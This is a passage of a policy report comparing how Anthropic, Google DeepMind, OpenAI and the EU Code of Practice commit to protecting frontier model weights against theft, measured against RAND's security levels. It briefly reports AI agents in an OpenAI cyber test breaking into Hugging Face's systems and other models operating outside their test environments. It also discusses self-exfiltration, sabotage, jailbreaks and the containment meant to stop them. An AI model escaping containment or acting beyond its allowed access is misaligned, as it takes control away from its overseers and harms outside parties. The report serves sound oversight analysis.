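The other two controls are more conventional. Employees' computers can run only approved programs, so malware opened by mistake should fail to start, though Anthropic claimed this protection only against less sophisticated malware. In the code repositories that hold weights and security systems, some changes need additional reviewers, programmers must sign their changes cryptographically, and a named team is responsible for each critical part. These rules should make it hard for an attacker who has corrupted a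 supplier's software or a programmer's account to insert a back door. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files.

Anthropic acknowledged that the work was unfinished. The first next step it listed was to reduce the exceptions and bypasses to its own controls. Security and related roles made up 5.2 per cent of its workforce, at the low end of the 5 to 10 per cent it had expected the standard to require.

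Most of the evidence that these measures met the standard comes from Anthropic itself. Outside auditors had reviewed an early design of the controls and suggested important improvements, but Anthropic did not publish their findings. It also cited certifications such as ISO 27001, which cover security management in general and do not test whether a criminal group could steal a model. Anthropic wrote that it believed its deployment measures met the deployment standard, but it made no equally direct statement about security, where it matched its measures to the criteria one by one.

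### Which attackers count

Anthropic's standard covers politically motivated hackers, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, some insiders, and state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes states that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can develop new attacks using zero-days. In the activation report, Anthropic described the excluded outsiders more loosely, as nation-state attackers and "advanced persistent threat" actors, without giving a number. The standard is the most explicit in the industry, but these differing descriptions leave its boundary slightly unclear.

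In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised that at this level states could not steal the weights "without significant expense". The later standard excludes states because the weapons threshold concerns models that help people with a basic technical education. A government with its own weapons scientists gains little from such a model, and Anthropic expected further testing to confirm this for Opus 4.

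Anthropic's reasoning holds only if a state that steals the weights keeps them to itself and guards them well, which is plausible for an intelligence service but not guaranteed. AI Lab Watch, a site that grades AI companies on safety, points out in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that a sophisticated thief might sell the weights, publish them or store them carelessly. Extremists could then obtain a model they could not have stolen themselves. AI Lab Watch complains that the companies avoid discussing this.

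The table sets the standard, and what Anthropic reported when it activated it, beside RAND's SL3.

| Point of comparison | RAND's SL3 | Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insiders | "Highly protected" against most attackers |
| Criminal groups | Included | Included, except about ten groups with state-level means |
| States targeting the developer | Left to SL4 and SL5 | Excluded |
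| Insiders without access to systems that process weights | Included | Included |
| Insiders who have such access or can request it | Included | Excluded |
| Limits on outbound data | Suggested total below 1 per cent of the weights' size a year | "Preliminary" limits, no figures |
| People with access | Caps of 20 to 100, depending on the kind of access | Time-limited access with a second person's approval, no cap stated |
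| Independent security layers | Two | No number stated |
| Security staff | Two dozen or 5 per cent of the workforce, whichever is larger | 5 to 10 per cent expected, 5.2 per cent reported |
| Outside testing | Elite team with the code, the design and an employee's login | Renowned independent testers, starting access not stated |

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard and RAND's SL3 are close in the protection they require against outsiders. The ten state-backed groups that ASL-3 does not cover would probably count as OC4 in RAND's scheme, and SL3 is not expected to stop those either. Many of the remaining gaps are in what Anthropic has published, and it may well have a cap on access that it prefers not to reveal. The clear difference in substance is over insiders. ASL-3 does not cover the insiders best placed to steal the weights, so Anthropic could not claim the outcome that defines SL3. The company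 does not claim to have reached SL3 or any other RAND level, and its standard lists RAND's report among several pieces of guidance to follow "where appropriate".

### The change to the insider exclusion

Before 14 May 2025, the standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from its scope. That day, Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. It activated the standard the same month. Anthropic called the change a minor revision to a footnote.

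The footnote defines an insider as "sophisticated" if they have standing access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access, and as "basic" otherwise. Skill plays no part in the definition, so a mediocre engineer who can request an hour's access counts as sophisticated. Two-party control still applies to that engineer, but Anthropic no longer had to show that its defences would stop such an engineer from stealing the weights.

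Anthropic gave its reasons in a changelog, which its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) reproduces. In the company's view, the weapons threat requires large numbers of people to get hold of an unguarded model. It considers a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably defeats the safeguards, more likely to cause this than theft, and it thinks the few employees capable of stealing the weights add little to the risk. The policy also had a threshold for models that can automate AI research. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this threshold is the model sabotaging work inside the company, which does not require theft.

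The argument about numbers is weaker than it looks, because the risk depends on how many people end up with the model, and one thief could share it with everyone by torrent. Mistral's 2024 leak came from a single employee of a customer with legitimate access. Anthropic could reply that very few of its employees would want to leak a model. That is probably true, but it is an argument about motives, and Anthropic does not make it in the changelog.

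AI Lab Watch also objected that many outsiders can, by default, hack an insider, so a developer that is vulnerable to many of its insiders is also vulnerable to many outsiders. The standard formally covers criminal gangs, including one that takes over an engineer's laptop, but that gang then has whatever access the engineer has. Anthropic designed the physical key and the second approver partly for this case, and they may still stop the gang. But if Anthropic isn't confident that these controls would stop the engineer, it has less reason to be confident that they would stop a gang that convincingly impersonates the engineer.

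AI Lab Watch also wrote that Anthropic added the exclusion "at the last minute", presumably because it had to meet the standard and could not meet the old version. The timing is consistent with this, since none of Anthropic's stated reasons depended on new information. It could have given them in October 2024 or March 2025, when it published earlier versions with the narrower exclusion. The activation announcement also listed defences against more sophisticated insiders among the things Anthropic still had to improve. However, Anthropic may simply have read the details of its standard more carefully when it was about to be bound by them. No published evidence shows whether it would have failed the earlier test. Anthropic set the standard itself, and it changed the standard and judged its own compliance within the same month.

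*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on an online forum, argues that the corporate espionage teams covered by the standard must include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. These companies run the data centres that hold Anthropic's weights and also compete with Anthropic. If their staff count as insiders with access, the footnote excludes them. But the footnote is attached to the words "internal employees", which most naturally means Anthropic's own. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against their own insiders, but this does not help if a partner's leadership steals the weights. Confidential computing would address the problem more directly, but RAND's lists include it only from SL4.

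### Version 3.0 and the promise about states

Above ASL-3, the earlier policy also promised an ASL-4 security standard, meant to stop even states from stealing the weights. Anthropic would need to meet it once its models could dramatically accelerate AI development, but the policy left the details for later. In 2025, AI Lab Watch said that without a plan this was little better than "trust us". It doubted that Anthropic was on track to stop states by 2027, and expected developers to abandon such plans because strong security is expensive. The policy also said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent ones.

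On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and gave up the promise in that form. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains that the company had implemented ASL-3 alone at reasonable cost but might find the higher levels impossible without collective action. It gives the example of weight security, where RAND had described SL5 as "currently not possible". Anthropic wrote that it could have defined ASL-4 so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the intent of the policy. It therefore separated what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The thresholds and measures below come from version 3.4, in force since July 2026.

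| What the models can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the industry on theft |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training to make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams gain no dangerous help from stolen weights |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses | Security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 |
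| Automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams | Ambitious security research, and central records of AI development that AI systems check for threats | Roughly SL4, plus controls on every insider, up to the chief executive |

Anthropic's policy thus uses RAND's scale only in its recommendations to the industry. Those recommendations are also the only place where the policy returns to insiders with full access.

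Even the recommended SL4 falls short of Anthropic's goal for automated research, which is an argument that theft will not help even users backed by top-tier states. SL4 is not designed to stop such states' top-priority operations, and a system that automates AI research would be an obvious target for one. AI Lab Watch had compared the old ASL-4 promise to SL5 and called anything less very inadequate for such systems. Anthropic softens the requirement further by exempting actors bound by a credible safety regime, who would not need to treat each other as threats.

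Some conditional commitments remain. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case in line with the recommendations, or until it loses its lead. If all its competitors at that level can make such a case, it will match them or delay. Neither commitment covers the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and their security is uneven. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) notes that under the original policy Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not put adequate measures in place in time.

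The rewrite also loosened ASL-3. Version 3.4 no longer lists which attackers are in and out of scope or the criteria Anthropic had to meet. The company commits to keeping its protections at least as rigorous as before, including "a number of noteworthy security controls". It hopes and expects that these will keep it highly protected against most attackers, but declines to promise any specific level of effectiveness. That may be more honest, since no defender can guarantee results against attackers who keep adapting, but it also gives outsiders fewer specific commitments to hold the company to.

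### Roadmap goals and Risk Reports

Anthropic now sets its concrete security targets in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which its Responsible Scaling Policy describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. Zvi argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the rewritten policy, that hardly any meaningful commitments about releasing models remained.

In the edition of 19 October 2026, Anthropic (2026) aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. The goal covers protection against both theft and tampering, and recently expanded to include the physical security of data centres because the company is building its own. In the same document, Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate top-level research as soon as early 2027. It recommends SL4 to everyone for models with that capability, so the deadline for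 its main security goal may fall months after such models arrive.

Anthropic calls its more exotic security measures moonshot projects. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists the original candidates from February 2026, including a pilot in which all work on models, even internal research, goes through interfaces that give no access to raw weights, and another for continuous vetting of staff in high-risk roles. RAND's SL3 list already includes similar measures, namely guarded interfaces and repeated screening. Anthropic may have had partial versions of these, but if it still considered full versions experimental, it had probably not implemented the whole SL3 benchmark by February 2026.

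Anthropic chose two other projects. One is a prototype that signs a model's outputs so that staff can verify which set of weights produced them, which protects more against tampering than theft. The other is a small mock-up of research under extreme security, with networks cut off from the outside. In May 2026 Anthropic postponed the first phase of the mock-up from mid-May to the end of September to concentrate on the list of improvements. It also said early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

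By October, Anthropic was somewhat more positive about isolation. It had built test environments to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, though it had not concentrated on the accompanying physical security, and it planned to run finished models in isolated environments "in the near future". Running models in isolation is easier than doing research in isolation, because running a model is more predictable, while researchers constantly need new code and data.

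Every three to six months Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report describing its security measures and any notable departures from what it reported before. The first, in February 2026, had an appendix on weight security. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the second, identifies the models' growing skill at hacking as the biggest cause of changes throughout the report, including in its weight-security appendix. Yet the policy has no threshold for hacking. The exclusion of states rested on the claim that a stolen model would add little to their ability to do harm, which is much easier to believe of a model that gives basic help with weapons than of one that is expert at hacking.

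The August report also disclosed a gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the programs that screen for misuse. According to rud.is, the gap lasted eleven months before the company noticed it. This shows that a control can fail for months while its owner believes it works. Although the gap was unrelated to theft, it is a reason to want outside checks on the security controls too.

Those checks have so far focused on other risks. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had access to non-public material when it reviewed the February report's argument about automated research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Another METR review covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The policy requires a full external review only when a report covers models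 past the automated-research threshold and omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can also request one, but Zvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report.

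## Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's security commitments

Anthropic wrote its own security standard and described the attackers in its own words, but Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, uses RAND's levels. Its Frontier Safety Framework recommends RAND levels at which developers should protect models with particular dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework names no RAND level. It lists the controls OpenAI wants around its more dangerous models, but does not specify which attackers those controls should stop.

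### Google's levels from 2024 to 2026

Google DeepMind published the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024, about two weeks before RAND announced its finished report. The framework drew on an earlier RAND paper but used its own security scale from 0 to 4, with rough RAND equivalents. Level 0 was ordinary industry practice, such as multifactor login. Level 1, roughly RAND's third level, reduced the number of people who could reach the raw weights of the most valuable models. Level 2 stopped nearly everyone outside the core research team from reaching them alone. Level 3 required anyone who still had such access to work on hardened machines with extra logging. Level 4, roughly RAND's fifth, generally prevented people from reading the weights and required the model to run on confidential-computing hardware.

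Google also defined seven Critical Capability Levels, its term for capabilities at which a model could pose severe risk without extra safeguards. It had not yet decided which security level each one required. Google promised that if a model reached the thresholds in its early-warning tests before the right protections were ready, it would pause development or deployment, or take other steps to ensure that no model reached a critical level without appropriate security.

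Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, released in February 2025, dropped Google's own scale and recommended a RAND security level for each threshold. Google revised the thresholds that September and raised some of the levels in April 2026.

| What the model can do | Version 2.0, February 2025 | Version 3.0, September 2025 | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with limited resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | SL2 | SL2 | SL2+ |
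| Make attacks on poorly defended organisations drastically cheaper | SL2 | Threshold dropped | Threshold dropped |
| Give substantial help with high-impact cyberattacks | SL2 | SL2 | SL2+ |
| Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings (exploratory) | No threshold | SL2 | SL2+ |
| Substantially accelerate AI progress | SL3 | SL3 | SL3 |
| Fully automate AI research at a competitive cost | SL4, by the whole field | SL4, by the whole field | SL4, by the whole field |

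Google bases these levels mostly on who would use a stolen model and how much damage they could do. The people who would gain most from help with weapons have few resources, so Google considers them unlikely to mount an OC3 operation (the class that includes criminal syndicates and insiders). That may be right, but they could also get the model from a more capable thief, an objection AI Lab Watch raised about Anthropic.

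Google concedes that well-resourced states might want models that could aid cyberattacks. But it argues against higher security levels for these models because defenders can also automate their work, society can adapt, and strict security slows innovation. This argument depends on how quickly defenders can act, since a thief can use a stolen model the same day, while a hospital may take months to fix the flaws the model finds.

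Google recommends more protection for models that speed up AI research, because a thief could use one to build more powerful models with other dangerous capabilities. For models that only speed up research, it recommends no higher than SL3, because it expects the gains to come from models built into a company's workflows, which would make the weights alone less valuable to a thief.

### Security Level 2+

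RAND has no level between SL2 and SL3, so "Security Level 2+" is Google's own addition. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines it as SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Examples include a dedicated insider-risk team, background checks for staff with sensitive access, and a response team on call at all hours. Google also suggests test attacks that imitate highly capable hacking groups.

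Insiders and criminal syndicates are also the attackers that define SL3, but Google's example measures for SL3 add controls that prevent anyone from accessing the weights on their own and that block data from leaving. Its examples for SL2+ are mostly ways to choose trustworthy staff, contain risky software and notice attacks. At SL2+, an engineer who passed the background check and later turned against the company might therefore still be able to copy the weights without help, and Google would depend on its insider-risk team to notice. Google says each level "may include" these measures, so its actual systems could be stricter than the examples.

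Google raised the security level for weapons but did not update the explanation beside it, which is still that the likely users could not mount an OC3 attack. That was a reason for stopping at SL2. Google may now think that gangs and insiders matter because they might pass the model on, but it has not written this down.

Version 3.1 also covers the unauthorised modification of weights, and SL2+ can include checking training data for signs of tampering. Both measures go beyond RAND's levels, which do not cover sabotage. Google also relies on its security measures to stop a model from copying itself out of Google's systems. It acknowledges that RAND did not design the levels for the risks of automated AI research, but calls them the most useful reference available.

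A GovAI researcher welcomed SL2+ in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, especially for its attention to insiders, but criticised the new governance section as thin. In that section, Google does not specify who can block a release or when it will bring in outside experts.

### What "generally aligned with" commits Google to

When Google recommends "security level 3", it means security "at a level generally aligned with" RAND's SL3. In a footnote, Google says it means RAND's goals and principles, not its benchmarks, which are lists of controls. RAND warned against treating these lists as a standard, and following the goals instead is reasonable for a company whose infrastructure may differ from what RAND had in mind.

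But the choice makes Google's claims hard to check. RAND's definition of SL3 is already loose, and "generally aligned" loosens it further. For example, RAND's list allows 20 people to copy the weights of a model at SL3. If Google allowed 60, it could still call its security generally aligned with SL3, and it might be right if its monitoring were good enough. An outsider could not settle the matter by counting people and would need the results of attempted break-ins. Google runs such tests but does not commit in the framework to publishing the results.

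The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, noted that Google does not specify the measures for each level. Google says this is because it expects them to "evolve substantially". Since version 3.0, it has given short lists of examples, which show the kind of measures it has in mind but do not set minimum requirements. The examples for SL4 include isolating the weights, improving data-centre security and reducing what attackers can target.

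Google also recommends the levels to other developers. It describes each as the minimum that the whole field should apply to models with a given capability, and says its own security may often exceed it. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) called security a "collective-action problem", because one developer's precautions achieve much less if others do not take them. In version 2.0, Google warned that its own adoption of the protocols "may depend" on whether others adopted similar ones.

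Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) removed that sentence and set out when Google would accept the risk of a model that had crossed a threshold. Google can put the recommended security level in place. It can also judge its existing security adequate on other grounds, such as a match with rivals' security, or decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Google can therefore comply fully with its framework without ever reaching the level it recommends.

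### The first test, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

The levels first mattered in practice in August 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Google had concluded that an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not reach the threshold for weapons. According to AI Lab Watch, Google said that Deep Think might have dangerous weapons-related capabilities and that it had implemented SL2, as the framework recommended. Google had not established that Deep Think crossed the threshold, so this was a precaution, like Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.

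AI Lab Watch found the SL2 claim "totally credible", although Google gave no evidence for it. A company with Google's experience in security should be able to stop most opportunistic professionals. But AI Lab Watch objected that SL2 was too low. It thought SL3 was appropriate for the leading models of the time, because criminals might steal and publish the weights.

That objection has merit, because SL2 is not meant to stop insiders or a gang that spends months on a single target. Google claimed this level for a model that might help people make weapons of mass destruction. Three months earlier, Anthropic had responded to a similar concern by activating its ASL-3 standard, which is meant to protect against attackers including criminal groups. Google's actual protection may have been much better than SL2. Its move to SL2+ eight months after that claim closes part of the gap between its recommendation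 and SL3, at least for future models.

### OpenAI's controls for "High" capability

By December 2025, twelve companies had published frontier safety policies, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found provisions on weight security in eleven of them. OpenAI's policy has two capability thresholds: "High," for models that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and "Critical," for models that create a new kind of risk. OpenAI applies them to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the use of AI to develop better AI).

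At the High capability level, OpenAI requires security controls during development, but other safeguards only before release. This timing makes sense because a thief can steal a model during development, but customers cannot misuse it until it is released. At the Critical level, OpenAI requires the other safeguards during development too.

OpenAI listed the security controls for High in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025. The list begins with threat modelling and overlapping layers of defence. Staff get access only to what their jobs require, and they must log in from company-managed devices using more than a password. OpenAI also commits to reviewing the security of its code and its suppliers' software, monitoring its systems around the clock, and staging attacks on itself. The rules are stricter for model weights, which require tightly limited access, authorisation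 by more than one person, and continuous monitoring for unusual activity. Outside auditors are to check the controls regularly, and OpenAI is to publish a summary of the findings and key metrics.

A company that did all this thoroughly should stop amateurs and most professional hackers who look for easy targets, which corresponds roughly to SL1 and SL2. The rule requiring more than one person to authorise access resembles the measures on RAND's SL3 list and would hinder a dishonest engineer.

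OpenAI does not give enough detail to show whether the controls would stop a determined criminal gang. "Strictly limited" access could mean 15 people or 300. OpenAI also does not specify how fast data may leave the network, or how many defences must fail before a thief reaches the weights. The list contains nothing like the investor vetting or the hardware limits on outbound data that RAND requires at SL4, so it should not be read as a claim that the controls would stop states that target OpenAI. In August 2025, AI Lab Watch guessed that OpenAI's real security was slightly above SL2, which fits the list.

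By then, OpenAI had released two models that it treated as High in biology, ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 and GPT-5 in August. It said it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks. AI Lab Watch inferred that OpenAI believed it met its own security standard, but complained that the company never said so outright, published nothing substantive about its security, and did not say which attackers it thought it could stop.

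OpenAI has good reason to keep some of this secret, since a detailed account of its defences would help thieves. But it could still use RAND's levels to say which attackers it expects to stop, and it could publish the auditors' conclusions without the technical details. Without either, an outsider can judge whether the list is sensible but can't check whether OpenAI follows it.

If an ordinary opportunistic hacker stole Google's model weights, the theft would be strong evidence against a claim by Google to have met SL2. A theft from OpenAI would be much weaker evidence that it had failed to meet its standard, because that standard is a list of practices. An auditor with full access to OpenAI could check those practices one by one, while an auditor at Google would first have to decide what "generally aligned" requires.

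### GPT-6 Astra and "Critical" capability

In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. It later gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same rating. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in GPT-6 Astra, which it was still developing. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests.

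A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find zero-days of every severity in many well-defended, important systems and build working exploits for them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

OpenAI responded with stricter controls for its more capable models, including isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, more monitoring, and "enhanced model weight protections and encryption". It paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the announcement as the latest sign of how fast cyber capabilities were advancing, after other models had operated outside their test environments.

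The pause came within a day of OpenAI's conclusion and was partial, since work that already met the requirements could continue. It implies that OpenAI had until then been running some Astra work under controls it now considered too weak. If a company discovers a dangerous capability by testing a finished or half-finished model, it already has weights worth stealing, and controls introduced in August could not have protected them in July.

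OpenAI did not explain what its enhanced weight protections were. Encryption protects weights in storage, but a computer ordinarily has to decrypt them to run the model, and an attacker who controls that computer can then read them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI did not say whether it used the technique. The network restrictions may help at least as much, because a thief also has to get the weights out.

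Separately, OpenAI had paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after agents in one of its cybersecurity tests, which did not involve Astra, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI used the time to strengthen the isolation, network controls and monitoring around its training, and it held back some larger training runs until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes the aim of the slowdown as better monitoring, alignment and containment. These measures are mainly meant to keep models from getting out, but some should also make theft harder, because fewer outside connections leave a thief fewer ways in.

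On 1 September OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer running it. It had also found several flaws in a hardened operating system and used them to gain full control from an ordinary user's account.

OpenAI then named two pathways to severe harm that it had to block: malicious people using the model, and the model itself taking unauthorised actions. It did not mention the theft of weights, though theft could belong under the first heading. Every safeguard that OpenAI described there works through its own service or the model's training, so none would restrain someone with a stolen copy for long. It planned to restrict the most advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first, with separate programs screening for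 misuse. It also reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests designed to get around its safeguards, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI promised more information about its security testing in Astra's system card, the technical report that accompanies a release. But the post was where OpenAI explained why Astra was safe enough to release, and it did not mention a way to get around most of the safeguards it described.

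The omission matters more because OpenAI had never published security controls for Critical models, as it had for High ones. In the 2025 framework, it promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified those controls. The August measures may be the controls it meant, or it may have an internal standard, but neither post sets out a general one. After the two-week training pause, OpenAI continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and outsiders cannot tell whether those controls satisfied the promise.

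If Google had built Astra, the model would almost certainly have crossed Google's threshold for help with cyberattacks, for which Google recommends SL2+. OpenAI treated the same abilities as its first Critical case and paused work because of them. The companies differ partly because Google has only one threshold for cyberattacks while OpenAI has two, and partly because Google believes defenders will adapt quickly enough that stronger weight security is not worthwhile.

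### One model under both frameworks

Suppose a developer builds a model that does 90% of the work in each of its AI research teams and costs about as much as the people it replaces. Humans still choose the projects and check the results. An improvement that took 20 weeks in 2024 now takes eight, so progress is 2.5 times as fast.

Under Google's framework, this model meets the threshold for acceleration, which requires a substantial increase over historical rates. It misses the threshold for SL4 because it does not "fully automate" the teams' work. Version 2.0 of the framework gave a doubling as an example of a substantial increase, and Google has given no figure since. The recommendation is therefore SL3, which does not cover attacks by states that target the company.

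Under OpenAI's framework, a model counts as High in self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The invented model easily qualifies, so OpenAI would require its High security controls, which it also requires for a model that helps novices make known biological weapons. Google, by contrast, asks for more security at this point than it does for the weapons model.

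If the model takes over the remaining tenth while progress stays at the same pace, Google's recommendation rises to SL4, which Google again says the whole field must adopt. It is unclear exactly when this happens, because the threshold is the ability to automate the work of "any team" of AI researchers at Google, which could mean every team or just one. OpenAI describes Critical self-improvement as fully automated AI research, but its definition requires the model either to be a superhuman research scientist or to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (four weeks, in OpenAI's example) and keep that up for several months. A model that does all the work at roughly human quality, with a new generation every eight weeks, could therefore still be rated only High.

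| Stage | Google's recommended level | OpenAI's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Gives novices substantial help with known biological weapons | SL2+ | High controls |
| Does nine-tenths of AI research, progress 2.5 times as fast | SL3 | High controls |
| Does all of it at human quality, progress still 2.5 times as fast | SL4, by the whole field | Probably still High controls |
| Does all of it, progress five times as fast for several months | SL4, by the whole field | Critical, so development halts until OpenAI has specified controls |

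At the last stage, OpenAI's rule is stricter than Google's in one respect, because it calls for a halt to development. But a halt does not protect existing weights. If OpenAI relied on the test of speed, the model would also have spent several months under High controls while the company confirmed that the faster pace was sustained. The test for a superhuman researcher could show earlier that the model had reached this stage, if OpenAI applied it in time.

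Google's own reasoning suggests that even SL4 is too low for models that automate AI research. Google set the level for weapons-related capabilities by asking who would gain from a stolen model and how well they could attack. A model that automates AI research is most useful to those with enormous computing power, namely a few large companies and the governments of powerful states. The most capable of those governments can mount OC5 operations, and such a model would be among their most valuable targets. Only SL5 is meant to stop OC5 operations, and neither Google nor OpenAI has committed to it.

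## The security provisions of the EU Code of Practice

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all revised the security policies they wrote for themselves, but in the European Union they also have a legal duty that they cannot change. The AI Act, which the EU passed in 2024, requires companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models to protect those models and their physical infrastructure adequately against cyberattack. The Act does not define adequate protection, so the European Commission appointed experts to draft a Code of Practice that would define it. From March 2025 the draft named RAND's SL3 as the minimum, but the final text, published that July, does not name a level.

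### The Act and the Code

The duty applies to models "with systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities are so advanced that their misuse or failure could do serious harm across the European market. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. In the Code's chapter on safety and security, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out ten commitments for the companies behind such models. The sixth deals with security. (The chapters on transparency and copyright also apply to less powerful models.)

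A developer can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that it may also use other appropriate methods, so a developer that never signed the Code could be fully compliant. Adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a developer could implement every security measure in it and still break the law if its protection was inadequate.

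The Code is the best available guide to what the EU means by "adequate". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called its safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. The drafters expected it to be temporary and thought it might serve until the EU adopted a formal technical standard.

The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Models already on the market when the duties began have a transition period, so a company's obligations for each model depend on when it released that model (Arab 48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026).

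### How SL3 entered the drafts and left them

The Commission chose independent experts to lead the drafting. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chaired the group that dealt with technical safeguards, including security. Around 1,000 people and organisations took part, among them developers, civil society groups and member states, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

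The first draft covered safety and security in a single measure. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, of December 2024, gave each its own commitment. It also suggested numerical targets for much of the developers' work, such as having 80 per cent of the tests for the highest risks meet the state of the art. The experts later removed these targets, partly because companies could meet them without achieving their purpose.

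The experts received 336 responses to the second draft. Some respondents objected that the security measures were too prescriptive, so the experts instead specified the result developers had to achieve. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published on 11 March, required developers to stop "well-resourced and motivated non-state-level adversaries", including human insiders and AI systems, and so meet "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent". The accompanying measures repeated the SL3 goal for general security, testing, the storage of weights, interfaces and insiders. Under each heading, the draft gave examples of controls but left developers free to choose others. A developer that reasonably foresaw attacks of RAND's OC4 class, the standard operations of capable states, had to aim for SL4.

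METR turned this draft of the Code into a template for a fictional company, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, which accurately summarises the requirement as "at least RAND SL3 security goals". The template also calls for SL4 or higher before the company develops a model that can substantially automate AI research, but notes that nobody had yet developed such measures. That capability threshold was METR's own example, since the draft Code tied SL4 to the expected attackers and not to a particular capability. When METR (2025) revised the template in August to match the final Code, the summary of security measures no longer mentioned SL3.

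| Point | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers to stop | Well-resourced non-state attackers, human insiders and AI systems | Those the developer names, which must include non-state outsiders and insiders |
| Minimum level | SL3 or equivalent | None |
| Capable states | SL4 if the developer foresees OC4 attacks | Covered only if the developer expects them |
| Listed controls | Examples | Required, unless the developer achieves the same objective in another way |
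| What to protect | Unreleased weights, training data, training code and algorithmic insights | The model and its physical infrastructure |
| Models weaker than an open-weight model | No exemption from the security commitment | Exempt |

The third draft, published in March, specified the security outcome developers would have to achieve but not the controls they would have to use. The final Code, published in July, instead lists controls and leaves the outcome largely to each developer. As with RAND's benchmarks, a company can implement every listed control and still not achieve the outcome.

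The final text also narrowed what developers have to protect. The third draft explicitly covered research insights, such as new training methods, but the final security measures concern weights and the systems around them, so any protection for research ideas is incidental.

The drafts came with notes explaining each change, but the final Code has none, so the reason for dropping SL3 has to be inferred. The change seems to reflect resistance to SL3 itself, not only the complaints about prescriptiveness that the experts had been responding to, because they made the list of controls firmer at the same time. SL3 would have required two independent layers of defence and tight control over researchers' access, while much of the final list is ordinary good practice.

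There were also reasonable grounds for avoiding a legal test based on RAND's scale. RAND had not intended its lists as a compliance regime, and a regulator would have had to set its own numerical threshold for "likely". These are stronger arguments for the EU to write a better definition of its own than for it to have none.

### A goal that each developer sets for itself

Under Measure 6.1, a developer must define a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers its security should stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and any other attackers the developer expects. The goal must also take account of the current and expected capabilities of the developer's models.

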